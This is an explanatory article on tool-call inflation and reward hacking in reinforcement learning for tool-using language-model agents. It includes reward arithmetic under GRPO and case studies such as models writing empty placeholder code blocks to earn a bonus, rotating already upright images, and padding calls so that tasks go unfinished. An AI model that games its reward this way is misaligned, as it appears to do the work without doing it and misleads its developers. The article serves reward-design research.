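# Tool-call inflation in agentic reinforcement learning: rewards that count actions without confirming task completion

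## How tool-using agents are trained and what tool-call inflation is

Tool-call inflation is a rise in the number of tool calls an AI agent makes during training, without a matching rise in the number of tasks it completes. It affects language-model agents that developers train by reinforcement learning to use outside programs such as search engines, code interpreters and booking systems. The suspected cause is usually a reward for the calls themselves, or for steps that look like progress, because an agent can then score well without completing its task.

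### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a program that scans the text for tool calls, which are requests to use outside tools. Each call names a tool and supplies arguments, such as a search query or an order number. The program runs the tool and appends the result to the text, and the model continues writing from there. It may reason further and call more tools before it writes a final answer or runs out of turns.

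Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained a chemistry agent that works this way and printed one of its runs in full. The model is asked for a compound's identifier in the PubChem database and then its molecular weight. It writes a sentence of reasoning and calls a lookup tool with the compound's name, and the server returns 612298. The model passes that number to a second tool, which returns 217.06, and writes its answer. Since 612298 is not in the question, the model could only write the second call after reading the result of the first.

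The full record of one attempt is a trajectory. Long, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Every Tool Call Count*, write it as

$$\tau = (r_1, c_1, o_1, \dots, r_K, c_K, o_K, y)$$

where each $r$ is a stretch of reasoning, $c$ the call that follows it, $o$ the tool's result and $y$ the final answer. Nothing fixes $K$, the number of calls, in advance. It depends on how the agent behaves, so training can push it up or down.

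Suppose a customer tells an online shop's customer-service agent that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent can look up orders, read the shop's refund policy, create refunds and edit customer details. It needs only three calls to find the order, read the policy and create the refund. The task succeeds if the refund record exists in the shop's database at the end and nothing else has changed. It fails if the agent promises a refund without creating the record, or creates the refund but also overwrites the customer's address. The environment state is the set of records that the agent's tools can read and change, and a final-state verifier is a program that checks those records after the attempt.

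### Learning from scored attempts

Training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce recorded examples of good tool use. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts tasks itself, a reward function gives each attempt a numerical score, and an algorithm uses the scores to adjust the model's weights.

A popular algorithm for training tool-using agents is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model makes several attempts at each task (five, in the chemistry work). GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and scales the difference by the spread of the group's rewards. The result is the attempt's group-relative advantage. The update then raises the probability of the text in above-average attempts and lowers it for below-average ones. Dariani and colleagues exclude tool results from this update because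 they come from the server rather than the model.

Suppose the refund agent makes five attempts, and two of them leave the correct record. Those two score 1 and the other three score 0, so the average is 0.4, and training makes the model more likely to repeat everything it did in the two successful attempts. In the basic version of the method, one advantage applies to the whole attempt, so if a successful attempt looked up the order four times, the three unnecessary lookups are reinforced as strongly as the refund itself. If all five attempts fail, they all score 0, so none beats the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

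### What a reward can pay for

An outcome reward comes once, at the end, and depends on the result. It is 1 if the final-state verifier finds the refund and no other change, and 0 otherwise. For agents that answer questions, the check usually compares the final answer with a reference answer.

A format reward pays for output in the right shape, such as properly closed tags and valid arguments, whatever the content. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, give the common recipe for research agents as a weighted sum of the two:

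$$R = \lambda R_{\text{format}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{answer}}$$

Process rewards score individual steps or stages. The refund agent might receive some reward for finding the right order, even if it then fails to create the refund. A tool-use bonus is a cruder method that adds reward for calling a tool, whatever the call achieved. Some developers use a gated bonus, which the agent receives only if it also completes the task or gives the correct final answer.

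In practice developers mix these rewards, and a process reward can be hard to distinguish from a tool-use bonus. *SEARL* (2026), a system whose agents create some of their own tools, combines a yes-or-no outcome reward with credit at each step for a plan that parses into subtasks, a tool call that executes and returns valid output, and correct format. Its designers treat all the step-level terms as guidance towards good behaviour. But an agent that looks up the same order for the fifth time also meets the condition for tool-call credit, because the call executes and returns valid output.

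### Why developers pay for tool use at all

Outcome rewards are tied to the task, but training on them alone often fails early on because the agent has too few successes to learn from. *Bench2Robust* (2026), which trains agents to recover from tool failures, gives a failed attempt up to 0.3 points in proportion to how many of the required actions it contains. Without this partial credit, 38% of the training tasks had zero reward variance, meaning every attempt at the task got the same score, so a method that learns by comparing attempts could not learn from them.

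Models also stop using tools. *ParaVT* (2026) describes a video-analysis run in which the average fell from 2.5 tool calls per attempt to none by the seventh training step. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the same decline in a model that could zoom into images and run code. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations with four or more calls each, then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. The share of attempts with any tool call dropped from 50.6% to 5.4%.

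It is tempting to read that as a failure, but accuracy in the same run rose from 43.5% to 66.2%. Hu and colleagues explain why with an idealized model of the training. If $I$ is the share of attempts that use tools, $C$ the success rate of those attempts and $D$ the success rate of attempts without tools, then $I$ changes at the rate

$$\dot{I} = I(1-I)(C-D)$$

so tool use grows only while it beats doing without. Before reinforcement learning, this particular model scored 63.5% with its tools switched off, 20 points better than with them on. Dropping them was largely the right move. It isn't always. *OpenReward* (2025), which trains a model to judge long answers with the help of tools, reports "lazy searching" when only the correctness of the judgment earns reward: the model skips its tools, guesses directly, and does noticeably worse on questions that need outside knowledge.

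A tool-use bonus is a simple way to try to address both problems. The agent can earn it on any attempt from the first training step, long before it can finish a task, and the bonus gives it a reason to keep calling tools. But the agent can also keep earning the bonus without ever finishing the task.

### Reward hacking and the boat that never finished

Developers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they train on a proxy they can compute. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define reward hacking as a shift during training towards outputs that raise the proxy but degrade the real objective. They connect it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

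The best-known example predates tool-using language models. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon and repeatedly knocked over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, despite catching fire, ramming other boats and going the wrong way.

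DeepMind (2020) attributes this to reward shaping, the practice of rewarding steps on the way to a goal. These rewards made circling score higher than racing, so more training or a more capable agent would not have brought the boat to the finish line. An order lookup that earns a bonus each time is like a target that reappears immediately, though whether an agent scores more by repeating the lookup depends on how the bonus compares with the reward for finishing.

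### What counts as inflation

Tool-call inflation is this kind of failure with calls instead of targets, but the term describes a trend in training without specifying its cause. Establishing it requires tracking both calls per attempt and the rate of completed tasks on comparable tasks.

Tool-call inflation was severe in one of Dariani and colleagues' runs, where the reward gave credit for reproducing the calls in a reference solution but did not penalize extra ones. Reference solutions averaged 3.15 calls per question. After 100 training steps, the model averaged 18.33, about half of them repeats of a tool it had already used, and in 97% of attempts it never gave an answer. Before training, the model answered 54% of the questions correctly and, judging by its tool-matching scores, made only about three calls per question.

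Most of those extra calls were probably padding calls, meaning calls whose removal would not change whether the task is completed. In the refund task, a second lookup of the same order is padding, but a second refund is worse because it breaks the requirement that nothing else change.

Tool calls can also increase for good reasons. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports that when a model was trained on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, its average rose from below one executable call per attempt to about one while accuracy improved. Harder tasks also need more calls; the chemistry questions, for example, take from two to six. If a training run moves on to harder questions halfway through, its call count should go up, and a chart of calls alone will look the same as inflation. Other cases fall in between, and whether the improvement is "matching" becomes a matter of judgment. *Diversity Over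 Frequency* (2026) reports a run on visual questions in which the share of attempts with at least one tool call rose from about 20% to 100%, with marginal gains.

Needless calls in attempts that succeed are a separate matter. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately induced such calls in *Spurious Tool Use*. During training, they added a meaningless tag resembling a search-index label to factual questions, which benefit from a web search. They then added the tag to school maths problems. The agent's search rate was 40.1% on tagged problems and 0.9% on the same problems without the tag, yet accuracy hardly differed (83.0% against 84.4%). Such calls take time and money, but the agent still completes the task. They count as inflation only if they increase during training without a matching rise in the completion rate.

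An agent may also ignore the results of its calls. A refund agent, for example, might read the policy every time and create the refund whatever the policy says. Ma and colleagues call this tool-call hacking, which means that the agent satisfies the format and gets the answer right, but its reasoning does not depend on what the tools returned. They test for it by altering the returned text and checking whether the answer changes. Tool-call hacking can occur without inflation, as when an agent makes one call per attempt throughout training and ignores the result each time. An agent that inflates its calls may also read every result carefully. Ma and colleagues limit the term to retrieval tools, which makes sense because a call that creates a refund takes effect even if the agent ignores the confirmation.

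### Other names for it

Similar terms for tool-call inflation sometimes cover different causes. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) uses "tool-call spamming" for a search agent that issued more and more redundant queries with no gain in accuracy, although its reward gave no credit for searching. This is one practitioner's account; it gives no search counts, and the run that removed only the search-cost term stopped early. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) uses "tool-spam" for what happens when the reward does give credit for successful calls. A reader who applies the remedy for one problem to the other may try to remove a bonus that the reward does not include.

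*OpenReward* uses "over-searching" for the counterpart of lazy searching, which appeared when the developers rewarded correct tool choice even if the model's final judgment was wrong. Verma uses the same word for an agent that received no such reward. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) uses "tool abuse", and *OTC* (2025) "cognitive offloading", for agents that call a tool when they could have reasoned out the answer themselves. Both terms therefore cover a good deal of wasted tool use in attempts that succeed.

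"Pseudo-parallelism" can occur in systems where one agent assigns work to others. Zhang uses the term for cases where the coordinating agent is rewarded for running work in parallel and so starts sub-agents that have nothing useful to do. This inflates the number of sub-agents, each of which may make its own tool calls.

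## Why paying for each call can reward an unfinished task

A tool-use bonus can make an unfinished task score higher than a finished one if it is large enough relative to the reward for finishing. In the simplest case, the developer pays a fixed amount for every call, so the total reward is

$$R = S\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{success}] + bN$$

where $S$ is the reward for completing the task, $\mathbf{1}[\text{success}]$ is 1 if the agent completes it and 0 otherwise, $b$ is the bonus per call and $N$ is the number of calls.

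### How many extra calls equal one finished task

In the refund task with $S = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, an agent that creates the correct refund in four calls scores $1 + 0.4 = 1.4$. An agent that looks up the order 14 times and never creates the refund also scores 1.4. One more lookup raises its score to 1.5, and training then favors the failed attempt over the successful one.

In general, a failure with $N_f$ calls outscores a success with $N_s$ calls when $bN_f > S + bN_s$, which rearranges to

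$$N_f - N_s > \frac{S}{b}$$

So $S/b$, which is 10 here, is the number of extra calls that earn as much reward as finishing the task. If the developer had set $b$ at 0.5, two extra calls would have earned as much.

The agent could also earn both rewards by creating the refund and then looking up the order until it runs out of turns. If padding doesn't interfere with the task, this behaviour scores highest, and the customer still gets the refund. Failures score higher than successes only when padding prevents the agent from finishing. This can easily happen, because agents have a limited number of turns and writing the final answer usually ends the attempt, so the agent can't earn any more reward. In the chemistry run where calls multiplied, Dariani and colleagues computed the reward from the calls alone. $S$ in the formula was therefore zero, and the model lost no reward by using up its budget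 without answering.

Hard tasks make the problem worse, because an agent that tries to complete one may fail anyway. Suppose a genuine attempt takes $N_t$ calls and succeeds with probability $p$, while a padding attempt takes $N_p$ calls and never succeeds. The genuine attempt earns $pS + bN_t$ on average and the padding attempt earns $bN_p$, so padding pays better when

$$N_p - N_t > \frac{pS}{b}$$

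If $S/b = 10$ and the agent completes a task 90% of the time, padding needs more than nine extra calls to earn more reward on average than attempting the task. At a 10% success rate, it needs only two. This is a problem for developers who add the bonus to help an agent that rarely succeeds, because padding needs the fewest extra calls when success is rare.

If an attempt can contain at most 20 calls, any $b$ below $1/20 = 0.05$ guarantees that no failure outscores a success. Training can still favour padding, however, because it favours whatever earns more on average. At $b = 0.04$, going from 4 calls to 20 earns an extra 0.64, so padding still earns more reward on average than trying to finish any task that the agent completes less than 64% of the time. Cutting $b$ to 0.01 lowers that threshold to 16%. A small enough bonus might therefore be fairly safe if the agent learned from raw rewards.

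### When every attempt fails

GRPO learns from group-relative advantages instead. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, write the advantage of attempt $i$ as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$, the standard deviation, measures the spread. They prove that when each attempt simply scores 1 or 0, the size of the update is proportional to $\sigma$. It is largest when half the attempts succeed and zero when all of them succeed or all fail. The spread of rewards in a group then reflects how much the attempts differ in success. A call bonus adds spread that has nothing to do with success.

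Suppose the refund agent makes four attempts, with 2, 4, 6 and 8 calls, and all four fail. Their rewards are $2b$, $4b$, $6b$ and $8b$, with an average of $5b$. The standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{(-3b)^2 + (-b)^2 + b^2 + (3b)^2}{4}} = \sqrt{5}\,b \approx 2.24b$$

Both the distance from the average and the standard deviation are multiples of $b$, so $b$ cancels when GRPO divides one by the other.

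| Calls in the failed attempt | Reward minus average, $b = 0.01$ | Reward minus average, $b = 1$ | GRPO advantage for either $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.03 | −3 | −1.34 |
| 4 | −0.01 | −1 | −0.45 |
| 6 | +0.01 | +1 | +0.45 |
| 8 | +0.03 | +3 | +1.34 |

A bonus of one hundredth of a point therefore pushes the agent towards eight calls as hard as a bonus of a full point. The push is also strong compared with what success earns. In a group of four with two successes, two failures and no bonus, each success has an advantage of +1, which is less than the +1.34 for the eight-call failure. (Some implementations compute the standard deviation slightly differently, or add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. The first choice changes the figures but $b$ still cancels. The second weakens the push only if the bonus is about as small as the constant.)

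Without the bonus, this would be what Bay and Yearick call a silent group, one in which all attempts score the same and the agent learns nothing. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ and makes $G$ attempts, the chance of a silent group is $p^G + (1-p)^G$, which is 66% for a task with a 5% success rate and eight attempts. Across the 215,608 problems in Big-Math, a collection of maths questions, they estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be silent, including those in which every attempt succeeds. That estimate is for problems without a call bonus, and the rate will differ on other tasks. Unless all attempts in a silent group make the same number of calls, adding a bonus would give them different scores, so the agent would learn to make more calls from nearly every such group.

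The bonus can also defeat a common safeguard. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards silent groups, whose rewards have a standard deviation of zero. If a developer applies that filter to the total reward, a group of failed attempts with unequal call counts passes it. Filtering on success alone would discard the group.

The size of $b$ does matter once at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose the four-call attempt in the example creates the refund and the other three still fail. With $b = 0.01$, the successful attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and all three failures have negative advantages. With $b = 1$, the successful attempt's advantage falls to −0.12 and the eight-call failure's rises to +1.27. A developer who tests a small bonus on tasks the agent sometimes completes could reasonably conclude that it is harmless, then see the number of calls rise when training moves to tasks the agent never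 completes.

### Dropping the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduces Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), a version of the algorithm that subtracts the average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. It omits the division because that step gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong, whose rewards hardly vary. Verma gives the example of a group that splits seven to one, where the small standard deviation inflates the advantages. A group whose rewards differ only by a tiny call bonus is a more extreme case.

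Without the division, the advantages in the all-failures group are the reward differences in the middle columns of the table. At $b = 0.01$, the eight-call failure gets +0.03, while a success in an evenly split group gets +0.5, about 17 times as much. At $b = 1$, the failure gets +3, six times as much as the success. Making the bonus smaller therefore weakens the push towards padding, whereas under GRPO it had no effect on this group.

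Making the bonus smaller does not change the direction of the push, though. If the agent fails every attempt at a task, the bonus is still the only thing it can learn from on that task. Many small pushes in the same direction can add up. Adam, a widely used optimizer, also rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients, so when almost every group in a run is failing, it can restore some of the strength that a small bonus was meant to remove.

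This prediction is based on arithmetic. The experiments in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* used maths problems with no tools and no call bonus. Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers than GRPO, but it removes an adjustment for response length as well as the division by the standard deviation, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the standard deviation alone.

### Other forms of bonus

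Developers can reward tool use without rewarding every call. In the table below, $C$ is the maximum number of rewarded calls and $D$ is the number of different tools the agent calls.

| Form | Bonus | Exploit that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Per call | $bN$ | Repeat any call until the turns run out |
| One-time | $b$ if $N \geq 1$ | Make one empty call, then guess or give up |
| Capped | $b\min(N, C)$ | Pad up to $C$ calls |
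| Per distinct tool | $bD$ | Call every tool once, needed or not |
| Decaying over training | $b_t N$, with $b_t$ falling to zero | Learn to pad early and keep the habit |

A one-time bonus removes the incentive to repeat calls, but a model can earn it with a single empty call. DeepEyesV2, an image-reasoning model, produced such calls as empty code blocks. *S1-VL* (2026), which describes a model for scientific questions with images, originally gave a perfect tool score to an attempt with no calls, and the model learned never to use a tool. The revised reward adds a one-time bonus for making at least one call and changes the tool score so that no calls earn zero, one call earns full marks and further calls earn progressively less. The model then kept using its tools, which shows that the bonus sustained the calls but not that they were useful. An attempt with exactly one call now gets the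 best tool score whether the question needs no calls or four.

Capping the bonus limits the reward from padding to $bC$. If that is less than $S$, no failure can outscore a success. But the agent still gains by padding up to the cap, and a single cap will be too high for some tasks and too low for others. Developers who have a reference solution for each task can use it to set the limit. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), on training agents for multi-step tool use, does this to limit extra calls, which its reward for covering the reference's steps encourages because each additional call has some chance of matching a step. In its example setting, a task whose reference has four calls allows six before any penalty applies, so the agent can add two padding calls without penalty.

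Rewarding each distinct tool once means a repeated order lookup earns nothing extra. But it also rewards the refund agent for calling the tool that edits customer details, and any edit that changes the record fails the task. The agent can collect more reward from unnecessary calls as the number of tools grows, and the collection behind the chemistry benchmark has 137. Dariani and colleagues anticipated that a model might call every tool in the pool, so when they scored the set of tool names, they also deducted for tools that were not in the reference solution. The model settled at 3.13 calls per question. Unlike a plain distinct-tool bonus, that deduction requires knowing which tools the task needs.

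Some bonuses shrink as the agent uses tools more. *Diversity Over Frequency* tests one from Pixel Reasoner, another image-reasoning model, in which an attempt with at least one call earns

$$\alpha\max(H - u,\, 0)$$

where $u$ is the share of attempts at that question that use a tool, $H$ is a target share and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Once tool use reaches the target, the bonus disappears. A separate penalty applies to attempts with more than a set number of calls. This should hold tool use near the target, yet it climbed with little gain in accuracy, as it had under the study's fixed bonus. The agent can collect this bonus on a wrong answer too, so an empty call is still enough.

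A bonus can also decay on a schedule, as in *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 model can act as a coordinator that splits a task among sub-agents. Moonshot rewarded it for creating sub-agents because it otherwise tended to do all the work itself. To discourage it from creating sub-agents without usefully dividing the task, Moonshot added a second reward for the share of sub-agents that finish their subtasks. This makes the exploit harder but still possible, since a sub-agent can finish a trivial subtask. Both rewards fall to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the overall task.

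Zhang interprets the two rewards as temporary scaffolding that gets the coordinator past the early stage in which it never creates sub-agents and so cannot learn when they help. The rewards then decay to zero so that the coordinator cannot keep exploiting them. This is plausible, but Zhang also notes that Moonshot has not published enough detail, including ablations (comparison runs with one component removed), for others to reproduce the method. It is therefore unclear how much the decay contributed.

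The schedule's effect also depends on the algorithm. Kimi K2.5's training objective subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so halving a bonus's weight halves its effect. Under standard GRPO, the same schedule would change nothing in a group where every attempt failed until the bonus reached zero, because the division would cancel each earlier reduction in weight.

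The agent may keep padding its attempts even after the bonus is gone. When every attempt in a group fails, the group again provides no training signal, so it does not discourage padding. In groups with some successes, training discourages padding only if padded attempts succeed less often than unpadded ones.

### Extra rewards that cancel out

Reinforcement learning researchers met this problem long before language-model agents. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) slides on reward shaping, they report that they first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap, it collected reward while riding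 towards the goal and received no penalty while riding away.

Robot soccer is a similar case. A designer who wants a robot to score goals might add a reward for getting to the ball, since the robot can't score without it. If the robot can collect that reward each time it touches the ball, it can earn more by touching the ball repeatedly than by scoring.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this. They assign each state of the environment a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might represent how close the state is to the goal. When an action moves the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$, the extra reward is

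$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $a$ is the action and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Their theorem is that adding a reward of this form never changes which behaviour is optimal. They also prove a kind of converse: apart from simple rescaling of the original reward, any other addition can make the optimal behaviour worse at the original task, unless one assumes more about the environment.

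It is easiest to see why when there is no discounting, so that $\gamma = 1$. If the agent goes from $s_1$ to $s_2$ to $s_3$ and back to $s_1$, its extra rewards add up to

$$[\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + [\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + [\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_3)] = 0$$

Around a loop, each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the agent gains nothing by going round it. Over a whole attempt, the total is the potential of the last state minus that of the first. In the undiscounted case, the theorem also requires the end state to have a potential of zero, so the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, and the agent's choices cannot change it.

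Klassen illustrates the difference with a short path on which each step costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. Adding 3 points for every forward step makes a forward step worth +2, while a step back still costs 1. The agent then gains a point each time it steps forward and back, and can do so forever. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 at each position, a step back costs an extra 3 points, so the round trip loses 2 points, as it would without shaping. Klassen also shows that this shaping lowers the value of every behaviour from a given state by the same amount, so it preserves the ranking of imperfect behaviours as well as the best one. This matters in practice because trained agents are rarely optimal.

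A call bonus does not meet the condition. When the refund agent looks up an order, the shop's database does not change, so $s' = s$ and a potential-based reward would give $\Phi(s) - \Phi(s) = 0$, whereas the call bonus gives $b$. The agent can repeat the lookup for more reward as often as its budget allows, like the bicycle riding in circles or the boat returning to the same three targets in OpenAI's example.

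The bonus would cancel out over a full attempt even if the state included the agent's transcript. The transcript gets longer with every call, so the agent would never return to the same state, and a developer could define the potential as $b$ times the number of calls so far. Each call would then raise the potential by exactly $b$. But the end state must have a potential of zero, so the developer would have to subtract $bN$, the entire bonus, at the end of the attempt.

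The same cancellation limits what potential-based shaping can do for agents trained with basic GRPO. All the attempts in a group start from the same task, so shaping adds the same $-\Phi(s_0)$ to each of their totals. GRPO removes this term when it subtracts the group average, so the shaping has no effect on learning. Shaping can speed up learning only if the agent receives it as credit for individual steps, for example through rewards based on progress in the environment state.

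## What happened in training runs that paid for tool use

Developers who rewarded models for using tools have reported different results, and much of the variation depends on what triggered the reward. A chemistry agent rewarded for matching a reference solution made nearly six times as many calls as that solution. One image model settled on making a single empty call, and another kept rotating a picture after it was upright.

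### A bonus for writing code

Hong, Zhao and colleagues (*DeepEyesV2*, 2025) wanted a model that answers questions about images by writing Python code and searching the web. Code lets the model crop an image, measure something in it or do a calculation. They applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, without first showing it examples of good tool use.

Hong and colleagues' first trial had no tool-use bonus. Early in training the model occasionally wrote code, but the code often had bugs or failed to run. The model gradually stopped writing code and gave short chains of reasoning followed by an answer. Hu and colleagues' formula predicts this decline when attempts with tools succeed less often than attempts without them, and this model did much worse with tools. The untrained model scored 45.6% on MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams, in its ordinary mode and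 36.2% when Hong and colleagues tested it in their tool-using setup.

A second trial added a bonus for generating code, borrowed from an earlier model called DeepEyes. At first the bonus seemed to work, and the model wrote correct code that ran. With more training, though, the model converged on writing exactly one code block per question, usually with placeholder comments that did nothing when executed.

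Settling on exactly one block fits a one-time bonus, since a bonus for every block would have favoured writing more of them.

Hong and colleagues describe the bonus as a reward for generating code, which leaves open whether an attempt with a wrong answer could also earn it. Placeholder comments would pay best either way. Suppose that working through real code gives the right answer 36% of the time, that reasoning alone gives it 46% of the time, and that a correct answer earns 1 and the bonus is 0.5. (The success rates are close to the MathVerse scores, and the size of the bonus is made up.)

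| What the model does | Average reward if any answer earns the bonus | Average reward if only correct answers earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons without code | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Relies on real code | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Reasons, and adds an empty block | 0.96 | 0.69 |

The empty block scores highest in both columns because it earns the bonus without risking the answer, so we can't tell from the result which rule was in force. But the result suggests that requiring a correct answer would not have been enough to stop this behaviour.

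The hack would also be hard to spot on a chart of tool calls, because one call per question looks like a sensible routine. Someone would have to read the code to see that the calls do nothing useful. It is less clear whether the hack counts as tool-call inflation. The model went from making occasional calls to making one on every question, but Hong and colleagues' plots for this trial show calls and response length rather than accuracy.

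The researchers responded by dropping the bonus for tool use and teaching the model to use tools before reinforcement learning. They collected demonstrations from stronger models, ran every tool call, and kept only the demonstrations with a correct answer and error-free code. After fine-tuning the model on these, they ran reinforcement learning with a reward for accuracy and format alone. For that stage, they chose questions that the original model rarely got right but could solve with tools.

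This time the average number of tool calls fell during reinforcement learning, while accuracy rose from 47.1% to 52.7% on MathVerse and from 56.8% to 63.7% on MMSearch, a test that requires web searches. The number of calls still varied widely between attempts. Hong and colleagues interpreted this as the model reserving tools for questions that required them.

The demonstrations probably mattered at least as much as the removal of the bonus. A model that can write working code is less likely to write an empty block, because real code improves its answers. The choice of questions also discouraged empty blocks by favouring ones where tools help. A bonus might have done little harm to a model prepared this way, or it might have brought the empty blocks back.

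### Bonuses for the right tool

In *Thinking with Programming Vision*, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a reward with a bonus that requires a specific, correct operation, so placeholder comments would not earn it. The reward was for CodeVision, a family of models that write code to repair images before answering questions about them. An image might be sideways or mirrored, or contain text too small to read without zooming in. Each training question comes with a list of the tools it requires and, where a crop is needed, the coordinates of the right region.

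The total reward has three parts:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \beta_1 \sum_t R_{\text{strategy}}(a_t) - \beta_2 P$$

$R_{\text{outcome}}$ gives 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.1 for correct format. $R_{\text{strategy}}$ contains the bonuses for tool use at each turn, and $P$ is the penalty term, which Guo and colleagues added because models exploited the bonuses.

Required tools share a maximum of 1 point, so if a question needs a rotation and a crop, each is worth up to half a point. A rotation or flip earns its share only the first time the model applies it correctly. A crop is scored by how well it overlaps the target region, and later crops earn only the improvement over the best one so far. The model gets a bonus if it carries out the required sequence with no redundant steps.

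Guo and colleagues also wanted to reward useful tools that nobody had listed, such as one that increases the contrast of a faded photograph. They compare eight attempts at each question. If the attempts that used an unlisted tool succeeded at a higher rate than the rest, and at most one of the rest succeeded, each successful attempt that used the tool gets a bonus equal to the difference in success rates. For example, if three of five attempts with the tool succeed and none of the other three do, the difference is 0.6. Any attempt that uses an unlisted tool and answers correctly also gets a separate bonus. These bonuses have a weight of 0.2, compared with 1 for the required tools.

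This design is far more careful than rewarding any code at all, but models still exploited it. Some kept cropping to improve the overlap slightly after they had the answer. Some rotated images that were already upright. Others tried rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees one after another, even if the first had fixed the image.

The repeated cropping follows from the rule that a crop earns reward only for improving on the best earlier overlap score. Suppose a model's first crop scores 0.6 and its second scores 0.5. The second earns nothing, but the model keeps the reward for the first. If a third crop scores 0.7, it earns another 0.1. The total can never exceed the best crop's score, so the model cannot increase it indefinitely, as the boat could by circling its three targets. But another crop can't reduce the bonus and might add to it, so the model has a small incentive to keep trying.

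The repeated rotations are stranger, because a rotation earns its bonus only once. The model probably repeats them because trying every rotation guarantees finding the right one without having to work out which one the image needs. Guo and colleagues trained with GRPO, which in its basic form reinforces every step of an above-average attempt, so it would also reinforce the needless rotations after the right one.

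The maximum bonus for using required tools equals the reward for a correct answer, so a model that fixes the image and then answers wrongly scores as much as one that answers correctly without fixing it. Guo and colleagues show an attempt in which the model, on its first turn, applied the 90-degree rotation the image needed. It then called more orientation tools and failed the question. Unlike a second lookup of the same order, these extra calls spoiled the corrected image, which the model needed to finish the task.

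Three penalties, each worth half a point, target these behaviours:

- One applies when the model takes more tool-call turns than the number of required tools plus one.
- Another applies when the model answers correctly after cropping a region that barely overlaps the right one.
- The last applies when the model uses an orientation tool on a question that requires no tools.

A model that cannot tell which of three rotations an image needs may try them blindly. Without a penalty for extra turns, and leaving aside the reward for the answer, it earns an average of 2/3 of a point for trying two rotations and a full point for trying all three. The turn limit allows two turns for one required tool, so a third rotation incurs a 0.5-point penalty, which reduces the full point to 0.5 and makes two tries the better choice. The penalty still allows one wasted call, and because it is a fixed amount, it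 does not increase as the model goes further over the limit.

Guo and colleagues also trained versions of their 7-billion-parameter model with parts of the reward removed, a check that few reports of reward hacking include. The table gives each version's accuracy in percent. OCRBench tests reading text in images, ChartQAPro tests reasoning about charts, and V* tests recognizing small details in large pictures. MVToolBench requires the model to fix an image's orientation and then zoom in on tiny text.

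| Version | OCRBench, upside down | ChartQAPro, mirrored | V* | MVToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 20.9 | 71.7 | 26.6 |
| Full reward | 72.3 | 30.1 | 83.7 | 60.1 |
| No tool bonuses | 60.9 | 28.9 | 78.5 | 50.7 |
| No penalties | 68.3 | 24.3 | 71.2 | 55.9 |

Without the bonuses, accuracy on MVToolBench was nearly ten points lower. Even without penalties, the model with bonuses did better on that test than the model without bonuses. On V*, though, the model without penalties scored slightly worse than it had before reinforcement learning, while the model without bonuses gained almost seven points. V* pictures are already upright, so a habit of rotating every picture could plausibly explain the drop.

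The experiment removes all three penalties together, so it can't show which one mattered. It also compares accuracy rather than call counts, so we don't know how many calls were padding.

Guo and colleagues' reward for successful use of unlisted tools counts any correct answer that involved an extra tool, even if the tool didn't help. The reward rose steadily during training, which they take as a sign that the model was discovering helpful tools, but it would also rise if the model learned to brighten images on questions it could already answer.

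### Paying a coordinator to delegate

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 earned its bonus for creating sub-agents rather than for calling tools directly. *Kimi K2.5* gives the coordinator's reward as

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

where $r_{\text{perf}}$ measures success on the overall task, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ pays for creating sub-agents and $r_{\text{finish}}$ is the share of sub-agents that complete their subtasks. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the two extra terms count.

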